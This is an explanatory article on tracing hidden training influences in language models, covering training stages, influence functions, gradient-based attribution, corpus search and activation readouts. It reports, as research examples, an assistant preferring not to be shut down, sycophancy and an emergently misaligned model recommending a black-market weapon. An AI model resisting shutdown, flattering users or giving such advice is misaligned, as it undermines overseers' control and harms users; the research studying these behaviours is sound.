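# Hidden training influences on language-model answers and how to surface them

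## How training leaves assumptions in a model without recording their source

Hidden training influences are assumptions, preferences and habits that a language model acquires in training and that affect its answers without being visible in them. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce answers by repeating that computation many times. Everything that goes into an answer comes from the input (the user's question and any accompanying documents or instructions) or from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers want to know how much of an answer came from each, and which part of training put the relevant assumption into the weights. Both questions are hard to answer, mostly because of how training works.

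### Next-token prediction and the gradient step

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each position in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write an answer, the software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

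Training applies the same computation to text whose next token is already known. The loss measures how badly the prediction went. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, added up over all positions:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. The formula does not include who wrote the text, where it appeared or whether it is true.

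The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, and it does so for a whole batch of texts at once. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, write the step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights before step t, ℓ(θₜ, z) for the loss on one training text z, and ∇ℓ for its gradient. The sum runs over the texts in the batch, and the learning rate ηₜ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training needs to keep only the new weights after the step. Wang and colleagues estimate that keeping each text's own gradient as well would mean storing millions of vectors as large as the model.

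### The stages of training

Most developers now train models in roughly the same sequence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes it as pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, plus any extra stages the developer chooses. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the data and the intermediate versions of the models from every stage. The figures below come from their report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

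Pre-training, the first and largest stage, trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights, that text was 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages made up 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. At about 4 million tokens per batch, that is some 1.4 to 1.5 million gradient steps. Most of a model's parametric knowledge (what it can supply from its weights, without help from the text in its context) comes from this stage. A shorter pass of 100 billion tokens, known as midtraining, follows with a larger share of mathematics, code and question-answering. The Olmo team included instructions and worked reasoning in this mix to prepare the model for later tuning, so "knowledge from pre-training" and "habits from tuning" are already not clearly separate.

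Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with example prompts paired with answers to imitate. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.27 million of these examples. Other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. Imitation can pass on more than skill, and the Olmo team evidently expected it to, because they removed examples that mentioned other developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. Versions of a model can also share training stages in ways a user would not guess. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, went through the SFT stage for written reasoning before its own.

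Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second network and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer is not always one that a person chose. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs with no human rater comparing the answers. They used a large model, Qwen 3 32B, for the preferred answers and a much smaller model of the same family for the rejected ones.

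The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A mathematics checker, for instance, returns 1 if the result matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts at this stage. Some were ordinary chat requests, which no program can mark right or wrong. Another language model graded those answers from 0 to 1, so that model's grading preferences also shaped the training.

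The later stages use far less data than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for all tuning after midtraining in the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training text. But the amount of data is a poor measure of its effect. The Olmo team kept question-and-answer data out of the main pre-training mix partly because such data has an outsized effect on test scores.

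### A sum of updates without labels

Write Δₜ for the change that step t makes to the weights, as Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. The weights after n steps are then

θₙ = θ₀ + Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₙ₋₁

that is, the starting weights plus a very long series of small changes. Written this way, the finished model looks as if one could take it apart again: split each change into the contributions of the texts in its batch, and add up the contributions of the text in question.

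Each gradient depends on the current weights, which all the earlier texts helped shape. Removing one text from step 1,000 would therefore slightly alter every later change. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early training text about quantum computing. It has little influence on the final model if many similar texts follow, since those could teach much the same thing, but more if it remains one of the few on its subject. How much a text contributed therefore depends on both the text and everything else in the run, including the order. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, reports that the influence of one example on another can change sign during training, from helping to hurting or the reverse.

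Measurements on real training runs are consistent with this account. Nishida and colleagues sampled training texts from 18 configurations of Pythia, a suite of small open research models, and estimated how far each text's update moved the weights towards their final values. Updates from literary texts aligned better with the final weights early in training, and those from scientific and technical texts did so later. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, 8 to 10% of the texts sampled near the end pushed the weights away from their final values. The estimates were made from saved intermediate versions of the models, and they correlate only moderately with exact values early in training (about 0.6 in the smallest model) but closely late in training (0.95).

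The effect of a single training step cannot be divided cleanly among its texts either. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with methods such as Adam, which carry over information from previous batches. A text's exact effect on the current step then also depends on those batches, as Nishida and colleagues acknowledge.

In reinforcement learning, a model can affect its own future training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) studies this case, in which removing one example would alter later examples as well as later gradients. Olmo 3 does this because it trains on answers it writes. For the 7-billion-weight version, the developers also dropped problems that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time, so its earlier training helped determine which problems it trained on later. The SFT version of Olmo 3 Think is a weighted average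 of two models from runs with different learning rates, so its weights did not come from a single series of training steps.

### Activations and directions

A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, but its activations change. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token while it processes an input. In one version of Llama 3, Meta's openly released model, the list has 4,096 entries, and one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

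A direction is a fixed vector in the space of a model's activations, which lie further along it when a particular concept is present. Researchers often find one by subtraction. Yang and colleagues looked for a direction for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and then offers two options, and for each question they paired a reply that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. The two texts differ only in their last token, a letter, and the average difference between their activations gives a candidate direction. The researchers then steered the model by adding the vector to its activations or subtracting it, to see whether agreement rose and fell with it. This tests whether the vector helps produce sycophancy or is only correlated with it.

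A model's activations can also carry information about when it learned something, which is a partial exception to the claim that training leaves no labels. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one set after another. The facts were about famous people under invented names, so that nothing from pre-training could help. Afterwards, the average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could tell names in the earliest set from names in the latest with about 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. After 30 further passes over all six sets shuffled together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

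A model's internal states can carry a trace of how recently training covered a subject, but the trace doesn't identify the text that taught a fact. Every fact in a set carries roughly the same trace, and more repetition shifts it in the same direction as recency does.

### Why one answer cannot show the mixture

An analogy from probability shows why inspecting an answer does not reveal how much of it came from training. A model's prior is what it leans towards before taking into account the evidence in the input. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, the final odds of candidate A over candidate B equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so different combinations of prior and evidence can produce the same final odds.

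| | Prior odds | Evidence in the input | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4:1 for A | 2:1 for B | 2:1 for A |
| Case 2 | even | 2:1 for A | 2:1 for A |

Both cases end with a two-in-three chance of A. In case 1 the documents favoured B but the prior outweighed them, while in case 2 the result came entirely from the documents. Somebody who sees only the final odds cannot tell which happened, because those odds depend on two unknown quantities, the prior and the evidence. Infinitely many other combinations give the same result, such as a prior of 8:1 for A and evidence of 4:1 for B.

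This is only an analogy, since a language model does not store a prior and a piece of evidence as two separate numbers and multiply them. In one respect, separating the two influences is harder in a model, because the weights that produce the leaning also govern how the model reads the documents. There may be no unique answer to how much the leaning and the documents each contributed. The analogy still suggests a remedy, which is to make a second observation under changed conditions. Without the documents, case 1 gives 4:1 and case 2 gives even odds, which distinguishes two cases that a single observation could not.

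*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to rank genes as drug targets using only the supplied data. It was impossible to tell from any single output how much came from the data and how much from the model's memory. Cuccarese notes that the remembered part may be useful, so a hidden influence is not necessarily a mistake, but users need to be able to see it to decide whether they want it.

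### Three meanings of "influence"

An answer can be "influenced" in different senses. Suppose a model reads "The nurse picked up the phone and" and continues with "she". One explanation is that the model would have written something else if its training data had lacked certain texts about nurses. Another is that an activation at the word "nurse" carried an assumption about sex, and changing that activation would change the pronoun. A third is that the word "nurse" triggered the assumption, so replacing it with "plumber" would have produced "he". All three can be true of the same answer.

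Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the corresponding research problems data attribution, component attribution and feature attribution. They argue that the three differ mainly in perspective, since all use the same techniques: changing something and observing the output, computing gradients, or fitting a simple approximation to the model. Their point about technique is persuasive, but a result from one kind of attribution cannot replace a result from another. Replacing "nurse" with "plumber" shows that the word affects the answer, but not which of several billion training documents caused that effect.

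*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes feature attribution that divides a prediction into scores for each part of the input from the causal question of what would happen if someone changed that part. Most scoring methods show the effect of such a change only under assumptions that their users seldom state. The causal question is the relevant one for claims that an input "triggers" an assumption.

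Researchers have tried four ways to surface hidden influences. The first is to trace an answer back to the training examples that affected it most, to learn whether the answer would differ without them. The second is to read the model's activations, and alter them as a test, to learn whether an internal state carried the assumption. The third is to change the input, for instance by replacing names with codes, and compare the answers, to learn whether a feature of the input triggered the assumption. The fourth is to rely on the reasoning that the model writes alongside its answer. This reasoning may mention any of these kinds of influence, most readily a feature of the input, but it doesn't measure them.

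## The first view: trace the answer back to training examples

If a language model leans towards a certain answer, something in its training data made it do so, and people who hold the first view conclude that an explanation should name that data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, pointed out that most methods explain a prediction in terms of the finished model without explaining where the model came from. They asked instead what the model would have predicted if a particular training example had been missing.

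*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to look at the training data. An answer can have several possible origins, from plain recitation to original problem-solving, and the most influential training texts can help tell these apart. According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), these texts should contain thoughts nearly identical to those in the answer if the model spliced it together from remembered passages. If the model had learned something more general, they should share the answer's theme but little of its wording.

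The view also has a practical attraction, since a developer who knows which texts caused an unwanted habit can delete them and train again.

Training data attribution means scoring training examples by how much they affected a given output. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish finding data that shaped a behaviour from finding sources that merely support what the model wrote. A page that confirms a model's claim may not have influenced it. They also warn that removing a text, giving it less weight and replacing a mixture of texts are different changes, so an estimate of one change's effect does not carry over to the others.

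### From removing an example to a formula

The direct way to test a text's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Testing every document in the Olmo 3 pre-training corpus this way would take 3.87 billion training runs. An influence function is a formula that estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks.

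Suppose there are n training texts, and training has found the weights θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

Now give one text z an extra weight ε in this average. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = −1/n the extra weight exactly cancels the text's own share, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for any ε the best weights satisfy

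∇J(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(θ, z) = 0

If ε is small, these weights lie a small distance Δ from θ̂. The slope of J was zero at θ̂, and after a small move it is approximately HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives of J, which records how the slope changes as the weights move. Substituting this gives HΔ + ε ∇ℓ(θ̂, z) ≈ 0, and solving for Δ with ε = −1/n gives the estimated shift in the weights after removal:

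Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

What remains is to turn a shift in the weights into a change in the answer. Let q be the query, meaning a prompt together with the answer under investigation. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on q gives

predicted rise in loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(θ̂, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

A positive result means the answer would become less likely without z, so z supported it. Many papers write the formula with a minus sign and without 1/n because they calculate the effect of giving a text more weight rather than removing the text.

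The training gradient, ∇ℓ(θ̂, z), measures how strongly training on the text z would change each weight. A text that the model already predicts well has a gradient near zero and therefore little influence. Texts that the model predicts badly have large gradients, and Koh and Liang note that outliers can dominate a model for this reason.

The query gradient, ∇ℓ(θ̂, q), measures how sensitive this answer is to each weight. A training text can strongly affect weights that the answer doesn't depend on, in which case the product is close to zero.

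The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training data. In some directions, moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on many other texts, so removing z moves the weights only slightly. In other directions the loss is nearly flat, so the same pull moves them much further. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. Because of it, the formula gives a text on quantum computing less influence when the training data contains many similar texts.

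In a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images harmed the prediction for a test image with the same label. They looked so unlike the test image that they lowered the probability the classifier gave to its label. Leaving the Hessian out of the calculation hid this harm, because every training image with the same label then appeared to help and every image with the other label appeared to harm.

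### A worked example

The smallest useful model has one weight, θ. Fitting it to the data 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − x)² on each value x gives their mean, θ = 3. For a query value of 4, the loss is ½(3 − 4)² = 0.5. How much would this loss rise if the 6 had not been in the data?

The slope of ½(θ − x)² is θ − x, so the training gradient of the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the query gradient is 3 − 4 = −1. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so the Hessian and its inverse are both 1. The estimated shift is (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, which moves the fit from 3 to 2. Multiplying this shift by the query gradient gives a predicted rise in loss of (−1) × (−1) = 1.

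Refitting to the remaining data, 1 and 2, gives 1.5. The loss on the query is then ½(1.5 − 4)² = 3.125.

| | Influence estimate | Actual refit |
|---|---|---|
| Fit without the 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Loss on the query 4 | 1.5 | 3.125 |
| Rise from 0.5 | 1 | 2.625 |

The estimate has the right sign but is well under half the true size. One cause is that the formula measures resistance with all the data in place, including the 6. Once the 6 is removed, two points resist the move instead of three, so the fit moves further. The exact fit for any extra weight ε on the 6 follows the curve (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε). The influence function follows the straight line that touches this curve at ε = 0. At ε = −1/3, the line gives 2 and the curve gives 1.5.

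The other cause is that the query loss is also curved. The formula multiplies the shift by the slope at θ = 3, but the slope steepens as the fit moves away from 4. Even if the fit had stopped at 2, the loss would have risen by 1.5 instead of 1. That accounts for 0.5 of the missing 1.625, and the extra distance from 2 to 1.5 accounts for the remaining 1.125.

Both errors shrink when the removed example is a small part of the data. With a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 6, removing a single 6 shifts the fit by −3/2,999, and the estimate is −3/3,000. But removing all thousand 6s brings back the original gap between an estimated fit of 2 and a true fit of 1.5. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) found in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that adding a second-order term improved the estimates for groups in linear models. This error with large groups is a serious problem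 for tracing hidden assumptions in language models, which probably rest on many texts. If a thousand pages support the same stereotype, each page may have a tiny score even though the pages together account for the stereotype.

### What changes in a neural network

The derivation assumed that training reaches a single lowest point, which is reasonable for simple models. Koh and Liang tested the predictions on a basic classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of 500 influential images in turn and retrained, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones.

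Large networks violate the assumption. Many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, so "resistance" no longer makes sense.

Grosse and colleagues follow earlier work in using the Gauss–Newton Hessian as a substitute, because it never curves downwards, and they add a small constant λ to the resistance in every direction. The inverse then exists, but the formula now estimates the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes what would happen if someone took the finished model and changed how well it fits z, while penalizing any change in its outputs on other data and any movement of its weights. Such a local adjustment to one trained model could miss the larger reorganizations that might have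 happened had the text been absent from the start. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the local adjustment and left open how well it matches a real training run.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, question the goal itself. Leave-one-out results vary with the random choices in each training run, such as data order, so even a perfect calculation of the effect of removing one text could differ between runs.

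### Approximating the Hessian at scale

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 49 billion billion entries. That table is too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided forming it with an iterative calculation, but this can take thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Methods for language models replace the table with something smaller.

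Gradient similarity is the most drastic simplification because it leaves out the Hessian, treating every direction as equally resistant to change. The score measures how well a training text's gradient lines up with the query's. TracIn, an early method of this kind, adds up these scores across several saved versions of the model. Leaving out the Hessian avoids calculating curvature, but it can cause the same error as it did for the digit classifier.

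TrackStar keeps a rough version of the correction. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, describe the steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each training text, and divide each entry by the size that entry typically has. Otherwise a few weights with large gradients would dominate every comparison.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which multiplies it by a fixed random matrix and roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
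3. Correct for patterns that many gradients share. Part of this correction comes from the queries themselves, because without it the top results tended to copy the template of the question.
4. Scale every gradient to the same length, so that texts with unusually large gradients don't appear at the top for every query.

The score is the similarity between the two processed gradients. The computation required grows in proportion to the sizes of the model and the corpus, but the compressed gradients can be reused for any number of later queries. Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training text, with no preliminary filtering. The stored gradients still take up a lot of space, with 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, or about 24 trillion in total.

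EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is closer to the true curvature in theory. It treats the layers as independent, so that each has its own smaller Hessian. It then approximates each Hessian with two matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two matrices have about 17 million each and are easy to invert separately. The simpler version, K-FAC, stops there, but EK-FAC goes through the data again to measure how much the gradients vary along each direction the two matrices define, and corrects the approximation accordingly.

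| Method | Stand-in for the Hessian | Passes over the data to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | 0 |
| TrackStar | Correlations among compressed gradients | 1 |
| K-FAC | Two matrices per layer | 1 |
| EK-FAC | Two matrices per layer, with measured variances | 2 |

The passes come from Sindlinger and colleagues, who found that the second pass for EK-FAC did not clearly improve the results. In their controlled tests, high-scoring texts were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question.

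Besides fitting the Hessian, scoring a whole corpus requires a gradient for every text, which takes roughly as much computation as training on that corpus once more. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four H200 graphics processors. On a model with 3 billion weights, their software needed about a fifth of the memory that an older library used for K-FAC and EK-FAC. But each of these runs scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. Attribution on a very large model is now feasible with modest hardware, but attribution over trillions of tokens still takes a great deal of computation.

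### Grosse and colleagues' results from 2023

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to models with more than about 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. To save computation, they sometimes considered only texts that shared keywords with the query, and sometimes compared each training gradient with dozens of queries at once.

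In their best-known query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared phrases with this reply and almost nothing else. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another, about a governing coalition in Israel, contained the words "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a passage from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man dying of thirst in a desert. Both shared the reply's theme of wanting to survive but little of its wording.

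The same trend appeared across languages. When the researchers translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, the influential English texts kept more of their influence in the larger models.

The influence was also spread across many training texts. A small fraction of them accounted for most of it, but even the most influential text contributed far too little to explain a whole sentence, so the models did not appear to be reciting. Role-playing answers were influenced mainly by examples and descriptions of similar behaviour, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

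One weakness of the models was that a training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the prompt names a country and the answer is its capital, a text that names the capital before the country would have an influence score close to zero.

In the shutdown example, a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, but the researchers calculated the influences using a pre-trained model. They could therefore find stories that made the pre-trained model more likely to give such a reply, but could not compare the stories' effect with that of the later fine-tuning. They also searched only a fraction of the pre-training corpus and looked at only one type of layer, so they may have missed more influential texts.

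### Scoring examples against a concept

A query's loss depends on the exact words of the answer. Someone investigating sycophancy cares about a general tendency, and one flattering reply is a poor substitute for it, because its gradient also reflects the reply's topic and phrasing. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by changing one part of the formula. They choose a direction v in the model's activations that tracks the trait, and replace the query gradient with the gradient of the activation along v:

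score of z = −∇(v · a(θ̂, x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

Here a(θ̂, x) is the activation at a chosen layer for a test input x. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. The sign changes how to interpret the score, because a stronger trait raises the activation, whereas a more likely answer lowers the loss. With the minus sign, a positive score means that, by this estimate, the text z strengthened the trait inside the model, regardless of the words the model then produced.

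Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these mixtures, ranked the examples by score, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. Another language model then rated the answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil".

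Removing the top examples substantially reduced the trait in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. In the reverse experiment, training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the whole mixture. With the insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, and the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times as high. These results are unusually direct for attribution because the researchers changed the data and retrained instead of relying on the formula alone.

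One example shows why the direction helps. A model fine-tuned on the extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks, privacy and free speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by subject to see which groups had influenced this answer. Influence functions identified subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence identified slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, with nearly all of the influence coming from the bad half of the data.

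The method is no faster than the influence functions it replaces. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161 for influence functions, and neither figure includes the time needed to invert the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues therefore derived two faster approximations. Projection difference, which took 142 seconds, measures the difference along v between the activation produced by a training answer and the one produced by the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter, which took 57 seconds, measures only how far the training example's activation lies along v.

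The vector filter finds examples that resemble the trait, without estimating any effect of training. This works well when the harmful data look like the behaviour they cause. The filter gave the best overall result on a real collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning a base model on the full collection raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score with an evil score of 0.8.

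The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the wrong mathematics solutions, because a faulty sum doesn't look evil even if training on many of them makes a model act that way. The methods that use gradients were more reliable here, which is a good argument for using them, despite the computation they require, when nobody knows what the responsible data look like.

All of these experiments attribute behaviour to fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a pre-training corpus. An investigator must also first choose the trait and find its direction, so the method can explain a suspected habit but is less suited to discovering one nobody has thought of.

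### Searching the text instead

Searching the corpus for text that resembles the answer takes much less computation. BM25, a standard ranking formula from search engines, scores each document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives more weight to rare words. It ignores word order. It also doesn't use the model, so the same query returns the same list of documents even for two models that behave in opposite ways.

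In a paper presented at ICLR 2025, Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar on 5,415 facts, searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. BM25 placed a sentence stating the fact in its top ten for 77% of queries, against 50% for TrackStar and 11% for a version resembling TracIn. They then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved sentence. TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the right answer 2.2 times as much as BM25's did, although many of the most influential texts do not state the fact.

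BM25 is better at finding a source for a claim, and TrackStar is better at finding text that makes the model more likely to state it. However, the extra training step only measures a sentence's effect on a finished model, which may differ from its effect during training. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts and found that keyword search is hard to beat when the relevant texts share distinctive words with the query.

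*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares a model's output with trillions of training tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus, and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. It searches with a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary, since each comparison halves the part left to search. Searching 5.93 trillion tokens, the size of the Olmo 3 pre-training text, takes about 43 comparisons.

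Small changes to copied text can break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on copied code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind the paper's own method because the new names split the code into short pieces that many documents share.

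A match can also be real but reveal little about the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes using OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B, an earlier Olmo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision's share was bound to be small because a decision is very short, but the matches still mostly concern the wording around the judgement and don't show why the model judged one way rather than the other.

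A verbatim match shows that a text was in the corpus, but not that it affected the answer, because the model might have written the same common phrase without it. A text can also influence an answer without matching it verbatim, as the survival stories did with the shutdown reply.

### Access to the training data

Every method here needs the training data, and gradient-based methods also need the model's weights. Few models come with both. The Olmo models do, and Nvidia has released much of the data behind its Nemotron 3 models. DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Llama models have public weights, but their training data isn't public. The public has neither the weights nor the training data for the leading commercial models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

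Researchers have chosen models for which they had both the weights and the training data. Anthropic could study a 52-billion-weight model because it owned the model and the data. Chang and colleagues trained their own models on a public collection of web text, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained small ones from scratch. An outside researcher who notices a strange assumption in a commercial chatbot can look for similar behaviour in an open model and trace it there, but the two models may have learned the assumption from different texts.

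European law is of limited help. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This duty has applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers fill in an official template with details such as the names of large public datasets and a list of the most heavily used web domains. A reader might learn from this that a developer collected text from a particular news site, but not which articles. Computing an influence function requires the gradient of a specific text, and searching requires its words, so a summary is not enough for either.

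## The second view: read the model's internal states

An assumption learned in training can change an answer only by changing the computation that produces it, so people who hold the second view look for the assumption in the model's activations. This requires the model's weights but not its training data, so anyone can run an open model such as Llama or Gemma on the question that led to a strange answer and record its activations at every token.

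This reasoning has a gap, because part of an assumption can lie in the weights that turn one activation into the next, without appearing in any activation. When a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she", its activations may represent "nurse" at an early layer and "female" at a later one. Someone reading the activations would then find both concepts but not the link between them, which exists only in the weights.

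Even when the activations contain an assumption, they are several thousand unlabelled numbers, so most of the work in this area goes into interpreting them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone first choosing a concept, such as sycophancy, to look for. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

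h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction in this activation. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Because each activation uses so few directions, many directions come to match recognizable concepts, which researchers call features.

A person or another language model then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts in which it is strongest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that this step can be difficult and that the dictionary may have unpredictable gaps. An investigator can easily miss an assumption that no feature matches.

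### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the dictionary with ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, called a reading, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the reading alone. If it succeeds, the reading must contain much of the activation's information.

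The process has four steps:

1. Run the target model, meaning the model under investigation, on a text. Record the activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, whose usual numbers the software replaces with a scaled version of h. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets.
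3. Give the snippets, without the original text, to the reconstructor. This is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that h came from, and it outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Measure the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², averaged over many activations.

The researchers convert this loss into the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

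where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If activations lay at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the estimates missed by 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

Two plain copies of the target model cannot do this, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and its first readings are nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically brings the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. It also builds one model's guesses about how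 another works into the readings, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

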